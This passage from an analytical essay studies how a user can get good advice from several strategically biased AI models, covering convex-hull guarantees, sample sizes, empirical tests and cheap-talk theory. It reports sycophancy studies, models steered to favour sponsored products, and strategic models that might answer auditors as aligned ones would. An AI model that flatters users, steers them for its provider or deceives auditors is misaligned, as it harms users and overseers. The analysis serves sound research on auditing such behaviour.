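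Under this condition, agreement implies accuracy. If the mean squared difference between the two estimates is 4*e*, the mean squared distance of either estimate from what the parties would believe after pooling their information is at most 10*e*^(1/3). If the condition fails slightly, this limit rises by no more than the size of the failure. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) relaxes the condition and adds a weaker result that holds for any prior: two Bayesians who agree are at least as accurate as the best linear function of their combined information. This result doesn't help with the markers, because the best linear prediction from both of them is again one half.

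### What the guarantee is worth

Collina and colleagues combine these steps into a guarantee for a user who reports her estimates honestly and chooses by quantal response. In every equilibrium, she gets at least her first-best utility minus the losses in the table below. The conversation lasts *K* rounds and fails to produce agreement with probability *δ*. Otherwise, the estimates come within *ζ* = √(3|*A*|/(*Kδ*)) of each other. The last column is for two actions, *λ* = 6.9, *δ* = 0.01 and a very large *K*.

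| Source of the loss | Size | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The members' utilities average only roughly to hers | 2*ε* | depends on the members |
| Her estimates are imperfect | 20*ζ*^(1/3) + 2*δ* | 0.03 |
| The outcome depends on which member switches | exp(40*λζ*^(1/3)) − 1 + *δ* | 0.11 |
| She sometimes picks a worse action | ln&#124;*A*&#124;/*λ* | 0.10 |

The exponential comes from the stability of quantal response. If each possible switch leaves her estimates within 10*ζ*^(1/3) of the truth, then her estimates under any two switches are within 20*ζ*^(1/3) of each other, so her choice probabilities differ by a factor of at most exp(2*λ* × 20*ζ*^(1/3)).

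This term determines how long she must talk. To bring the exponential part down to 0.1, 40 × 6.9 × *ζ*^(1/3) must equal ln 1.1, or about 0.095. This makes *ζ*^(1/3) about 0.000345 and *ζ* about 4.1 × 10⁻¹¹. The number of rounds is then

*K* = 3 × 2 / (0.01 × *ζ*²) ≈ 3.5 × 10²³.

At a million rounds a second, this conversation would take about 11 billion years. The sharper bound on agreement would cut that time to a third. For utilities between 0 and 1, the guarantee is empty unless the exponential part is below 1, which takes 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rounds. After ten rounds the formula gives *ζ* = 7.7, although two estimates between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. Progress is slow because the error shrinks with the sixth root of *K*, so halving it takes 64 times as many rounds.

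The argument also has a gap. Frongillo and colleagues bound the average squared error, but Collina and colleagues restate this result as a limit on the error in every case where the parties agree. An average can be small even if the error is large in a few cases. Allowing an extra probability of failure would close the gap but require still more rounds.

These figures are upper limits, and real conversations may fall well below them. Frongillo and colleagues show that when information consists of substitutes, another protocol reaches agreement using a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the required precision. The theorem shows that a user who consults every member can come close to her first-best utility in the limit, but it guarantees nothing about a short conversation.

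### Choosing one member

In the selection game, the members again fix their conversation rules first. The user then works out how much utility she would get from each member as her only adviser, picks the member with the highest figure, and uses only that member in every case, whereas a router may pick a different model for each question. Every member's utility, including that of the members she didn't pick, depends on the actions she takes and not on whether it was chosen.

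If the convex hull condition holds with error *ε*, the user's expected utility in every equilibrium is at least *V* − 2*ε*, where *V* is the aligned benchmark. To prove this, suppose that in some equilibrium she gets less. Any member could then switch to the ideal rule, which gives her *V*. Since this is more than she currently gets, she would choose that member and hear from nobody else. The outcomes would be those of the ideal rule used alone, whichever member switched.

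The rest of the argument is the same as before. No member can gain by switching, so the weighted average of the members' utilities is no higher under the ideal rule than in the equilibrium. By the convex hull condition, the user's utility is then at most 2*ε* higher under the ideal rule. The equilibrium therefore gives her at least *V* − 2*ε*, which contradicts the assumption that she gets less.

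The proof requires all members to observe the same information, so that any of them could adopt the ideal rule. It assumes nothing about how that information relates to the user's own, or about how much a message can convey. When she consulted everybody, the other members' messages could make the outcome depend on which member had switched, but here she never hears those messages. If messages are too short to convey what the members know, *V* may be lower, but she still gets within 2*ε* of it.

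The doctor's three sponsors show how the pressure works. If each member uses the rule that would be best for it as her only adviser, consulting member 1 or 3 gives her 0.67 and consulting member 2 gives her 0.63. Suppose she breaks the tie by choosing member 1, whose rule leads her to give drug 1 to type C patients. Member 3 then gets 0.67 on average. If member 3 instead reveals every patient's type, she switches to it and gives drug 3 to type C patients, which raises its average to 0.80. Her own payoff rises to 0.70, the most any member can offer her.

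### What she has to know about each member

The doctor needs one number for each member, its value to her as her only adviser. She can estimate it by trying every member on a set of test cases and averaging the utility she gets from each member. If the cases are independent draws from those she will face later and utilities lie between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that an average over *n* cases misses the true value by more than *t* is at most 2 exp(−2*nt*²).

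For five models, the probability that any of the averages misses by more than *t* is at most five times as large. Setting 10 exp(−2*nt*²) equal to 0.05 with *n* = 1,000 gives

*t* = √(ln 200 / 2,000) ≈ 0.051.

From 1,000 scored cases, she can estimate all five values to within about 0.05, with 95 per cent confidence. The model with the highest score may still be worth about 0.10 less to her than the best one, which is a wide margin compared with the differences between the sponsors. She would need about 9,500 cases to tell a model worth 0.67 from one worth 0.70 with the same confidence.

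Errors in the scores also weaken the pressure on members to offer the user more, because she may not notice a slightly better offer. If every score is within *t* of the true value, the same proof guarantees her *V* minus the larger of 2*ε* and 2*t*. For the doctor, whose *ε* is zero, a *t* of 0.05 lowers the guarantee from 0.70 to 0.60.

Scoring cases may be harder than collecting enough of them. A past patient's record shows how well the prescribed drug worked, but not how well the other drugs would have worked. The doctor can score a model's advice only if she later learns the patient's type, or if she follows the advice and waits for the result. The members must also behave in the test as they will in use.

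### Simulated equilibria

Collina and colleagues simulated a simple version of the selection game, with one round of messages and a user who has no information of her own. Each member has a rule that assigns a recommended action to everything the member might observe. The researchers made up two tables of utilities, each with five members, and used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, to build a third with six members. They describe the tables as having about three to five states and three to nine actions, although the film table has six states, one for each genre. In the film table, the user's utility for a film is its average rating among all viewers, and each member's utility is the average among fans of one genre.

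The researchers looked for equilibria in two ways. The first was best-response dynamics, in which each member starts with the rule that would suit it best as the only adviser, and the user picks the member whose rule is best for her. The other members then take turns changing their rules whenever a change would make the user pick them and leave them better off. The process stops when no such change exists. The second was to list all the equilibria without randomised rules and take the worst one for the user.

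In one of the invented tables, adding members helps the user. In each of its three states, a different action is worth 0.92 to her, while a compromise action is worth 0.78 in every state. Each of the first three members rates the user's best action highly in one state but very low in the other two, and rates the compromise at 0.70 throughout. If the states are equally likely, member 1 alone recommends the user's best action in the state where it rates that action highly and the compromise otherwise, which gives her an average of 0.83. Once member 2 joins, the worst equilibrium gives her 0.87, and with member 3 she gets 0.92.

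Across the tables, the user gained significantly in most cases when she went from one member to two, and she did better when the convex hull condition held more closely. Her utility never fell below the theoretical limit, but this is mainly a check on the program, since the limit is a theorem. It is more informative that she did better than the limit in most cases. Some committees with *ε* above zero gave her exactly the limit, so no stronger guarantee can follow from *ε* alone. For about a quarter of the film committees, best-response dynamics led to a better result than the worst equilibrium.

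Such small tables cannot show whether real providers would reach an equilibrium, because nobody can list all the conversation rules a language model might follow. Three tables also yield at most 125 different committees, many with members in common, and the researchers designed the table just described so that the user would need several members. Their formulas score her as if she always followed the chosen member's recommendation. But in the equilibrium with two members, the compromise is recommended only in the third state. A user who inferred the state from that recommendation would take her best action there and get 0.92 with only two members.

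### What choosing one gains and gives up

Listening to fewer advisers can leave the user better informed. In Gradwohl and colleagues' example of the policymaker and two experts, the policymaker makes the right decision every time if she consults only the expert with the better rule. If she hears both, there is an equilibrium in which each biased expert (one who does not share her aims) always recommends the policy, and she implements it when both recommend it. If each expert has a 10 per cent chance of sharing her aims, she is then right only about 60 per cent of the time. A biased expert has no reason to disclose more, because the policymaker will hear the other expert whatever he does.

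This advantage depends on each member being able to tell the doctor what she needs. In the earlier example with two models that can answer only yes or no, one answer is worth at most 0.67 to her, while answers to two different questions can be worth 0.70. The selection game guarantees her 0.67, but she can't get 0.70 because she consults only one model.

The loss can be larger if the members have different information. In their paper on personalisation, Collina and colleagues let each provider have private data and find that the benchmark falls to what an aligned model could offer if it knew only the information all the providers have in common. If each drug company has data only on its own drug and the companies have no information in common, that benchmark is the 0.53 the doctor gets with no advice. Consulting all three might give her much more, but the theorem for consulting everybody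 doesn't guarantee that either, because no single member could reveal the best prescription.

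## Do real models' preferences cover those of a real user?

The doctor's sponsors satisfy the convex hull condition because the example gives each drug exactly one sponsor. Nobody chose the models on the market to meet this condition, so only experiments can show whether some weighted average of their preferences comes close to a given user's. Collina and colleagues tested this in three experiments, on moral judgements, film ratings and opinion polls.

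### Three tests of the condition

In each test, the researchers take a user's scores for a list of items and every member's scores for the same items. They look for the weighted average of the members' scores that best matches the user's. They measure the mismatch by mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the two scores, averaged over the items. They fit the weights on four fifths of the items, measure the error on the remaining fifth, and repeat with a different fifth each time until they have tested on every item.

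The moral test uses 1,000 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. No human takes part. GPT-4.1-mini stands in for the user, prompted to judge like an everyday person who relies on gut feeling and to score each action from 0 to 100. The committee members are the same model run with 100 rewordings of that prompt.

The film test represents the user by the average rating that human viewers in MovieLens gave each film with at least 20 ratings. The committee's members are 100 variants of a prompt that asks a language model to rate films as an average viewer would. The table shows the results with all 100 variants and compares each error with the best single variant's.

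| | ETHICS | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in error with non-negative weights | about 52% | about 75% |
| Cut in error if the weights must also sum to one | about 52% | about 71% |
| Variants with a non-zero weight (first row) | about 18 | about 26 |

The error fell as the number of variants grew, but each addition helped less than the last. The researchers also repeated both tests with members designed to differ. For ETHICS they wrote prompts for six moral outlooks, including those of a utilitarian, a legal analyst and a social justice advocate, and for MovieLens they wrote prompts for fans of six genres. They reworded these prompts to get 100 members again, and the fitted weights still did better than both the best single member and the simple average.

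The polling test compares models with individual people. Its dataset, OpinionQA, comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) and covers 15 Pew Research polls of Americans on topics such as privacy, politics and health. It also records the probability that each of nine language models gives to each possible answer. Collina and colleagues treat one respondent at a time as the user. Her utility is 1 for the answer she gave and 0 for every other answer, and a model's utility for an answer is the probability it gives that answer. They report results for four polls, with 50 randomly chosen respondents each. The best non-negative weighting of the models consistently had a lower error than the best single model, and the error generally fell as more models were added. A later paper by Collina and colleagues uses demographic groups instead of individuals. The polls are in English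 and cover only the United States, and the models date from 2023 or earlier.

### From average error to a guarantee

The *ε* in the theorems is the largest error on any action and state, in units of utility. The experiments report the average squared error, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. Taking the square root turns a 52 per cent cut in average squared error into only a 31 per cent cut in the typical error, and a 75 per cent cut into a 50 per cent cut.

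A small mean squared error can also hide a large error on a single scenario. Suppose a weighted average matches the user exactly on 999 of 1,000 scenarios and is off by 1 on the other. The mean squared error is 0.001, but even the best choice of constant leaves *ε* at 0.5. The theorem then guarantees her only the aligned benchmark minus 1, which is no guarantee when utilities lie between 0 and 1.

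Collina and colleagues point out that the proof for the selection game requires less than this. The weighted average has to match the user's utility only on average, over outcomes that can occur in an equilibrium or under the ideal rule. This is closer to what the experiments measure, but they average over a test set that counts every scenario equally. Strategic members steer the user towards actions that they value more than she does, and the match is likely to be worst for those actions.

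The researchers needed the user's own scores to fit the weights. This is valid for testing the condition, because the theorems require only that suitable weights exist, and checking the fit on held-out items guards against a lucky match. But the results don't give a user a way to combine models unless she has already scored many similar cases.

Another problem with the polling results is that averaging can reduce squared error without producing opinions closer to the user's. Suppose every question has two answers. One model always gives a single answer a probability of 1 and matches the respondent half of the time, and another always gives the opposite answer a probability of 1. Each model has an average squared error of 1 per question, summed over the two answers. Their equal average gives each answer a probability of one half, so its error is always 0.5, half that of either model, even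 though it never favors an answer. Some of the improvement on OpinionQA may come from this kind of hedging.

The other two tests are limited because they use a single base model. The ETHICS test checks whether a model under 100 rewordings can reproduce its own answers to the original wording. Copies of one model also tend to agree unusually often. When *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gave 16 models and a group of people a choice with no reward for matching or differing, two copies of the same model were substantially more likely than two people to pick the same answer. A committee of models from several companies might cover a wider range of preferences than these variants do, but its task would also be harder, because its user would not be a copy of one of its members.

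The tests are most relevant to accidental misalignment, where developers try to match the user's utility function but fail. None of them measures what a provider wants. For example, a model's opinion of a film does not reveal which film its provider would profit from recommending.

### The user plus independent noise

Collina and colleagues' Proposition 3 concerns accidental misalignment. It is the source of the formula that gave 295 and 1,178 models for the doctor, and it follows from applying Hoeffding's inequality to every pair of action and state. With 10 actions, 10 states, an *ε* of 0.05 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the number of models must exceed

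(ln 200 − ln 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = ln 4,000 / 0.005 ≈ 1,659.

The number of models needed depends much more on precision than on the size of the decision. Halving *ε* quadruples it, to about 6,600, while having 100 actions and 100 states would raise it only to about 2,580. For comparison, *The One-Word Census* (2026), a broad survey of how models answer simple questions, covered 105 models from more than twenty labs.

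The formula assumes that errors are independent, but the variants in the film test almost certainly share errors. On MovieLens, the simple average of 100 variants did worse than the best single variant. If the variants' errors were independent and averaged out to zero, the simple average would have one hundredth of their mean squared error, and the best variant could beat it only if its own squared error was even lower. That is unlikely when the variants are rewordings of one prompt. The fitted weights reduced the effect of shared errors by excluding about three quarters of the variants.

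Part of the shared error may be harmless. The theorems allow a constant *c*, but the fitted formula has none. If every variant rated every film half a star too low, the experiment would count this as error, although the offset would not change which film anybody prefers.

The ETHICS result is harder to interpret, because the user's scores depend on the wording of a prompt, as the members' do. If the original wording has quirks as large as the variants', even a perfect average of the variants would remove only about half of the error, so a cut of 52 per cent might be close to the best possible.

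### What models from different companies have in common

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked more than 70 models open-ended questions, such as requests for a metaphor or a slogan. They converted each answer into a vector representing its meaning and measured how similar the vectors were, with identical answers scoring 1. For the 25 models they report in detail, answers from different models to the same question had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same slogan word for word. The researchers warn that combining models whose training overlaps may not give real diversity.

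It is unclear how much of this similarity reflects shared ideas. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity between answers to unrelated questions, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same question share a topic and a format. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs that answered the same question with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original data did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Neither study measured how similar human answers would be.

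*The One-Word Census* avoids this measurement problem by counting exact matches. It asked models to choose one answer from many equally valid ones, and in one case *oak* made up 95 per cent of all answers. Models also agreed on second choices. When a model did not name ketchup as a condiment, it named mustard 91 per cent of the time. The heavily trained assistants from the major labs, which most users would put on a committee, were the most alike. Models with light training after the initial stage, or with a trained persona, differed the most.

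Models can agree in this way without breaking the convex hull condition. Nobody is worse off if every model names an oak, and if all members shared the user's utility function exactly, *ε* would be zero. The condition fails when the members agree with one another but not with the user, so testing it requires comparing the models with people.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries with the answers of 21 models. The people saw everyday requests to a chatbot, each with several possible responses, and chose the one they preferred. The responses differed along two dimensions from international surveys of values. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. The researchers scored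 the models' answers to the same requests on these dimensions. People's scores spread over the whole range, but when answering in English the models scored almost entirely on the secular-rational and self-expression side.

These scores allow a simple test of whether a person is inside the hull, because a weighted average cannot be lower than the lowest number in it. Zhang and colleagues report that 41 per cent of the people scored at least as high as the lowest model on both dimensions. For the other 59 per cent, no weighted average of the 21 models matches both scores. The true share outside the hull could be higher, because a person can pass this test on each dimension and still be outside the hull. It could also be lower, because each person made only about 14 choices bearing on the two dimensions, which makes individual scores more extreme than the preferences behind them. The models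 leaned less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

The models can express the missing values when asked. With ordinary sampling, a set of four answers included a traditional one 15 per cent of the time and a survival-oriented one 30 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked a single model for four responses representing diverse values, the rates rose to 60 per cent for traditional answers and 53 per cent for survival-oriented ones. A user can therefore get a wider range of answers from cooperative members by changing her prompt, but this won't change the aims of a strategic member, which its provider sets.

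Professional judgements can show the same pattern. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), several models rated transcripts of school lessons, and their ratings correlated more strongly with one another than with those of trained experts. Inconsistency among the experts could explain part of this gap. But the models' ratings for supposedly different teaching skills also rose and fell together, which suggests a shared notion of good teaching that averaging their ratings would preserve.

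There is some evidence that models' values are converging over time. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) estimated each model's utilities from forced choices, compared every pair of models, and found that larger models had more similar utilities. Part of this trend could come from the measurement method, because random inconsistency makes utilities look less alike and larger models may answer more consistently. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the values each model expresses became more tightly clustered over successive generations of GPT, Qwen and Llama, but that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant moved different models in different directions. Tighter clusters with different centres could still surround a user's preferences, so this result is less worrying for the hull's coverage than the similarity between models that *Utility Engineering* found.

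### Biases that leave a user outside the hull

No weighting can cancel a bias that all members share and the user lacks, as in the trial with two prosecutors. A tendency to keep customers happy is such a bias, since every company has customers. Weighting can cancel the loyalty to their own makers that Finke and Casper measured, since each company's models favour a different company.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, is the best-documented example. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged the poster to be at fault in every case, but the models on average said that the poster was not at fault in 51 per cent of them. The Decoder's report on the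 version published in *Science* in 2026 notes that even the least sycophantic model approved of users' behaviour far more often than people did. No weighted average of those models can therefore bring the approval rate down to the human one.

Suppose a user was in the wrong in a quarrel. Apologising is worth 0.6 to her, and standing firm is worth 0.5. Three providers value her interests but also gain 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 when she stands firm, because users come back to a model that takes their side. Standing firm is therefore worth 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 to them, while apologising is worth 0.6. The best weighting puts everything on the first provider. That provider overvalues standing firm by 0.2, and the best constant splits this error evenly between the two actions, so *ε* is 0.1. The guarantee falls to 0.2 below the aligned benchmark. Adding a fourth provider with a gain of 0.2 or more would not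 improve it.

Newer models are also biased in the same direction, though by different amounts. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) measured how often models praised a user's moral reasoning more than it deserved, and found rates of 41.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 53.9 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 67.7 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash. An average of Claude and DeepSeek could reach zero only with weights of about 2.6 on Claude and −1.6 on DeepSeek, and the theorem doesn't allow negative weights. On economics questions, Claude's rate was only 1.3 per cent, so a user might be outside the hull for personal advice but inside it for technical questions.

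Competition may not reduce this bias, because users like it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Sycophantic answers also made them less willing to repair the conflict and more convinced that they were right. If a user in the selection game scores members by how much she likes their answers, a provider can win her over with flattery. The game will then serve the preferences she reveals in the trial, even if she would reject them on reflection.

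### How an auditor could look for them

Collina and colleagues leave open how to audit a set of models for the convex hull condition. Much of the calculation is straightforward once the auditor has the utilities. To get them, the auditor would list actions and states that matter to the user, record the user's utilities before she sees any model's answers, and elicit each model's utilities for the same list. The forced choices in *Utility Engineering* are one way to elicit the models' utilities.

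A simple check compares two actions, *a* and *b*, in the same state *y*. If the condition holds with error *ε*, the user's difference *u(a,y)* − *u(b,y)* must lie between the smallest and largest of the members' differences, to within 2*ε*. In the quarrel, the value of standing firm minus the value of apologising is −0.1 for the user and at least +0.1 for every provider. These differ by at least 0.2, so *ε* is at least 0.1. Running this check on every pair of actions would find the cases where the members' differences are all above the user's or all below it.

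*Utility Engineering* compares models by cosine similarity, which is positive when two lists of numbers point in broadly the same direction. The auditor should compare the members' biases rather than their utilities, which may be similar because they all match the user's. To find a member's bias, the auditor subtracts the user's utilities from the member's, then removes the average within each state, because a constant added throughout a state does no harm. If the biases of every two members have a positive cosine similarity, no set of non-negative weights can cancel them.

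To find *ε* itself, the auditor would search for the weights and constants that make the largest mismatch on the list as small as possible. This is a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem that software solves quickly. Its solution also picks out the change in outcomes that the members all value more than the user does by the widest margin, and so shows where the shared bias lies. (Such a change may be one that every member would accept and she would refuse, as in Harsanyi's theorem.)

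The result covers only the listed cases. If the auditor then tests 1,000 more cases at random and finds no mismatch above *ε*, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of all such cases have a larger mismatch. Strategic members could still steer the user into those rare cases. The auditor should also use the same product and language as the user, since *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that sycophancy varies with both.

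Eliciting the right utilities is the hardest part. A model's stated preferences may not match its provider's aims, and a strategic committee member could answer the auditor's questions as an aligned model would. Evidence about the provider would be more reliable, such as records of which versions of a model it tested, what it measured, and which version it released. If these records showed that every provider with a model on the committee chose the version that kept users talking longest, the auditor would have found a shared bias without questioning the models.

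## What if members can lie and are not bound to a fixed policy?

The user's guarantees depend on the members committing to fixed conversation rules, whether she consults every member or only the best one. Collina and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that new weights are expensive to train.

But the weights are only part of the rule. A provider can quickly and cheaply rewrite the system prompt or put a different version of the model behind the same product name. In Wu and colleagues' flight-booking experiments, an instruction in the system prompt was enough to make most models favour the sponsored flight. A user who had scored a model on 1,000 cases would have to start again after such a change, and she might not notice that it had happened.

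Memory weakens the assumption of a fixed policy in a different way. A model that remembers its user could answer her first hundred questions honestly and slant its answers after that. Its policy would never have changed, but a user who had tested it only on short histories would not know how it behaves after long ones. Agents that adapt to the user's own method weaken the assumption further, because neither side then moves first.

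Economists call communication without commitment cheap talk. The sender sees the state, then says whatever suits him, with no penalty for lying. An equilibrium now has to include the user too. She must interpret each message correctly given how the members choose what to say, and they must say what is best for them given how she interprets it.

### What a single expert can convey

Suppose the doctor has chosen a drug and must now set the dose *y*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best dose *θ* is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale, and her loss is the squared error (*y* − *θ*)². She asks the manufacturer's model, which has access to *θ*. The company earns more from larger doses, so the model's loss is (*y* − *θ* − 0.1)², which is lowest at a dose of *θ* + 0.1. The doctor knows about this difference of 0.1.

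She cannot correct for it by subtracting 0.1 from the model's recommendation. If the model predicts that she will do that, it will add 0.2 to the best dose. If she subtracts 0.2, it will add 0.3, and so on.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed what is left. In equilibrium, the sender in effect divides the scale into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the state. Here there can be at most two. Let the boundary between them be *a*. The doctor prescribes the middle of the interval she hears about, which is *a*/2 for the lower one and (1 + *a*)/2 for the upper one. When the best dose is exactly *a*, the model must be indifferent between these two doses, or it would misreport cases close to the boundary. So the dose it wants, *a* + 0.1, must lie halfway between them:

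*a* + 0.1 = (2*a* + 1)/4, which gives *a* = 0.3.

The model therefore tells her whether the best dose is below or above 0.3, and she prescribes 0.15 or 0.65. The same calculation at any boundary shows that each interval must be 0.4 longer than the one below it. Three intervals would total more than 1 in length, so the model cannot convey the best dose more precisely.

Over an interval of length *L*, the average squared error is *L*²/12. The doctor's average loss is therefore (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if she had no advice and 0 if she knew the best dose.

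The model loses too. Since her doses are right on average, its average loss is always hers plus 0.01, so it would do best by revealing everything, and it would commit to that rule in advance if it could. It fails to do so under cheap talk only because, once it has seen a patient's record, it has a reason to ask for a slightly higher dose. Commitment would therefore help both sides here, whereas in the prosecutor's case it helped only the prosecutor.

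### Why the guarantee from rivalry fails

Cheap talk always has an equilibrium in which the user learns nothing. If she ignores every message, the members have no reason to make their messages informative, and if the messages are uninformative, she is right to ignore them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and Krishna and Morgan (1999) point out in *A Model of Expertise* that it still exists with two experts. So no one can prove that every equilibrium of cheap talk is good for the user, even if the convex hull condition holds exactly.

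The proof for committed members fails at its first step. In that step, a member that switches to the ideal rule gives the user at least the aligned benchmark, because she sees the switch and responds to it. Under cheap talk she does not see the switch and keeps interpreting the member's messages as before, so a member may gain nothing by becoming honest.

The trial with two lawyers shows how much the judge can lose without commitment. With commitment, she reached the right verdict in every equilibrium, for an average utility of 2. Now suppose that both lawyers see the truth and then say whatever they like. The prosecutor wants a conviction and the defender an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Given how the judge responds to each pair of statements, the lawyers are playing a game in which one tries to raise the probability of conviction and the other to lower it. A game between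 exact opponents has a single value, and this game is the same whether or not the defendant is guilty, so the probability of conviction must be the same in both cases. The judge can then do no better than convict everybody. In every equilibrium she gets 5/3, the same as without any lawyers, although her utility is still the sum of theirs.

### A second expert

These lawyers are an extreme case, since neither would ever accept the other's verdict. Advisers with milder aims can keep each other honest even when they are free to lie.

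Suppose the doctor also consults an insurer's model. The insurer pays for the drug and would like a dose of *θ* − 0.1. Krishna and Morgan study experts who speak in turn, with the second hearing the first. If the insurer's model goes first, the doctor prescribes the dose it recommends unless the manufacturer's model recommends one at least 0.2 higher, in which case she prescribes that dose instead.

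If the best dose is 0.5 and the insurer's model reports 0.5, the manufacturer's model, whose target is 0.6, can either accept 0.5 or object and get 0.7 or more. Both 0.5 and 0.7 miss its target by 0.1, so it has no reason to object. If the insurer's model instead reports 0.45, the manufacturer's model can object and get 0.65, which is closer to its target. The insurer's model therefore does not understate the dose, because the insurer, which wants 0.4, would end up with 0.65 instead of the 0.5 that an honest report would have produced.

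The threat works whenever the best dose is below 0.8. Above that, a dose 0.2 higher would be off the scale, so the doctor learns only that the best dose is above 0.8 and prescribes 0.9. Her average loss is 0.2³/12, or about 0.0007, compared with 0.031 from the manufacturer's model alone. In the published version of their paper, *A model of expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan add that full revelation may be possible if the experts can also rebut each other in a longer debate.

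A second expert with a bias in the same direction does not help. In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, one expert wants 1/40 more than the decision maker does, and the other wants 1/9 more. The table gives the decision maker's average loss.

| Whom she consults | Average loss |
|---|---|
| The less biased expert | 0.0083 |
| The more biased expert | 0.0332 |
| Both, each unaware of the other | 0.0081 |
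| Both, each aware of the other, with both affecting her decision | 0.0247 |

The loss in the last row is for the best equilibrium of this kind. Combining the reports would help her slightly if the experts did not know about each other. Once they do, consulting both makes her worse off than consulting the less biased one alone. If the first expert exaggerates a little, the second does not want to correct him, since both want the higher figure. Krishna and Morgan show that everyone, including the more biased expert, would prefer beforehand that she consult only the less biased one. A doctor who adds a second manufacturer's model for balance may therefore get less information than she had before.

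Opposite biases stop helping when they are too large. In Krishna and Morgan's model, two experts reveal nothing if each has a bias of at least half the length of the scale, even if their biases are opposite.

### Contradictory reports

Questioning the members separately may seem safer, because neither can adjust its report to the other's. The user can compare the two reports, which will match if both members are honest. In a draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (1999) finds that two experts with opposite biases can both be honest in equilibrium under this arrangement if the sizes of their biases add up to no more than half the length of the scale. The doctor's two models, with biases of 0.1 in each direction, meet this condition.

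The equilibrium requires the user to respond to conflicting reports in a way that ensures no member gains by lying, even though she doesn't know who lied. She can do this because, in theory, honest members never contradict each other, so nothing limits what she may believe when reports conflict. Battaglini shows that she loses this freedom if each member has even a tiny chance of misreading the state. Reports then sometimes conflict by accident, she must interpret the conflict by the laws of probability, and at least one member gains by distorting its report. Language models misread things often enough for this result to matter.

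Cheap talk has many equilibria, so the existence of an honest one is weak evidence that members will actually be honest. With three members who all know the truth, the user could believe whatever the majority reports. If the other two were honest, no member could change the outcome by itself, so honesty would be an equilibrium whatever the members wanted. But the same would be true of three prosecutors who all want a conviction, and it is hard to imagine them staying honest when each would be better off if they all called every defendant guilty.

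### Questions with more than one dimension

Suppose a doctor must choose both the dose of a drug and the length of treatment. The manufacturer gains from larger doses but has no stake in the length. A clinic that charges by the week gains from longer treatment but has no stake in the dose. The doctor can ask the manufacturer's model about the length and the clinic's model about the dose. Neither model has a reason to lie, since each can influence only the part of the decision where its owner's interests don't conflict with hers.

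Battaglini showed that this works even if every member is biased on both questions. In an example with dose and length measured in suitable units, the true best treatment is (4, 3), and each party's loss is the squared distance from its ideal. The first member wants to add (2, 1) to the best treatment, and the second wants to add (1, 2). The doctor asks each member for one number, a combination of dose *x* and length *z* weighted in proportion to the *other* member's bias.

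- Member 1 reports *x* + 2*z*, which is 4 + 6 = 10.
- Member 2 reports 2*x* + *z*, which is 8 + 3 = 11.

Only *x* = 4 and *z* = 3 fit both reports, so she learns the best treatment. If member 1 reports 13 instead of 10, the doctor solves *x* + 2*z* = 13 and 2*x* + *z* = 11, and prescribes (3, 5). The squared distance between the treatment and the (6, 4) that member 1 wants rises from 5 to 10, so the lie hurts member 1. Any other false report would hurt it too. Member 2's report holds 2*x* + *z* at 11, so member 1 can move the treatment only along a line at right angles to its own bias, and the true best treatment is the point on that line closest to what it wants.

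The same two questions would still produce honest answers if both biases were a hundred times as large. According to the published version, Battaglini (2002), full revelation is possible for almost any pair of biases, however large. The exceptions are biases that point in the same or exactly opposite directions, as when the manufacturer and the insurer disagree only about the dose. The construction also works despite occasional mistakes, because every pair of numbers corresponds to some possible treatment and no report can contradict another.

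However, the doctor has to choose the questions herself. Battaglini's draft describes the 1977 debate in the US House of Representatives over the Clean Air Act, when environmentalists spoke almost entirely about health and the environment, and their opponents about unemployment in the car industry. Each side volunteered evidence on the issue where it was most biased. According to the theory, the legislators should believe the environmentalists about unemployment and their opponents about health and the environment. They would also need to know the direction of each side's bias. A doctor who wrongly believes that the manufacturer has no stake in the length of treatment will get a slanted answer about it.

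Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, found a further weakness in Battaglini's method, which assumes that the answer can lie anywhere on an unlimited plane. Most real decisions have limits. In their example, a policymaker divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education, and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. Following Battaglini, the policymaker asks the right-wing analyst how much education needs and the left-wing analyst how much the military needs, and gives the rest to healthcare.

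Suppose the budget is 100 and the analysts report 70 for education and 40 for the military. The figures add up to more than the budget, so the policymaker knows that somebody has lied, but not who. She needs a response that would leave neither analyst better off for having lied. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that if the biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions, some pairs of reports allow no such response, so full revelation is impossible. It remains possible if the combined length of the two biases is at most half the greatest distance between any two states.

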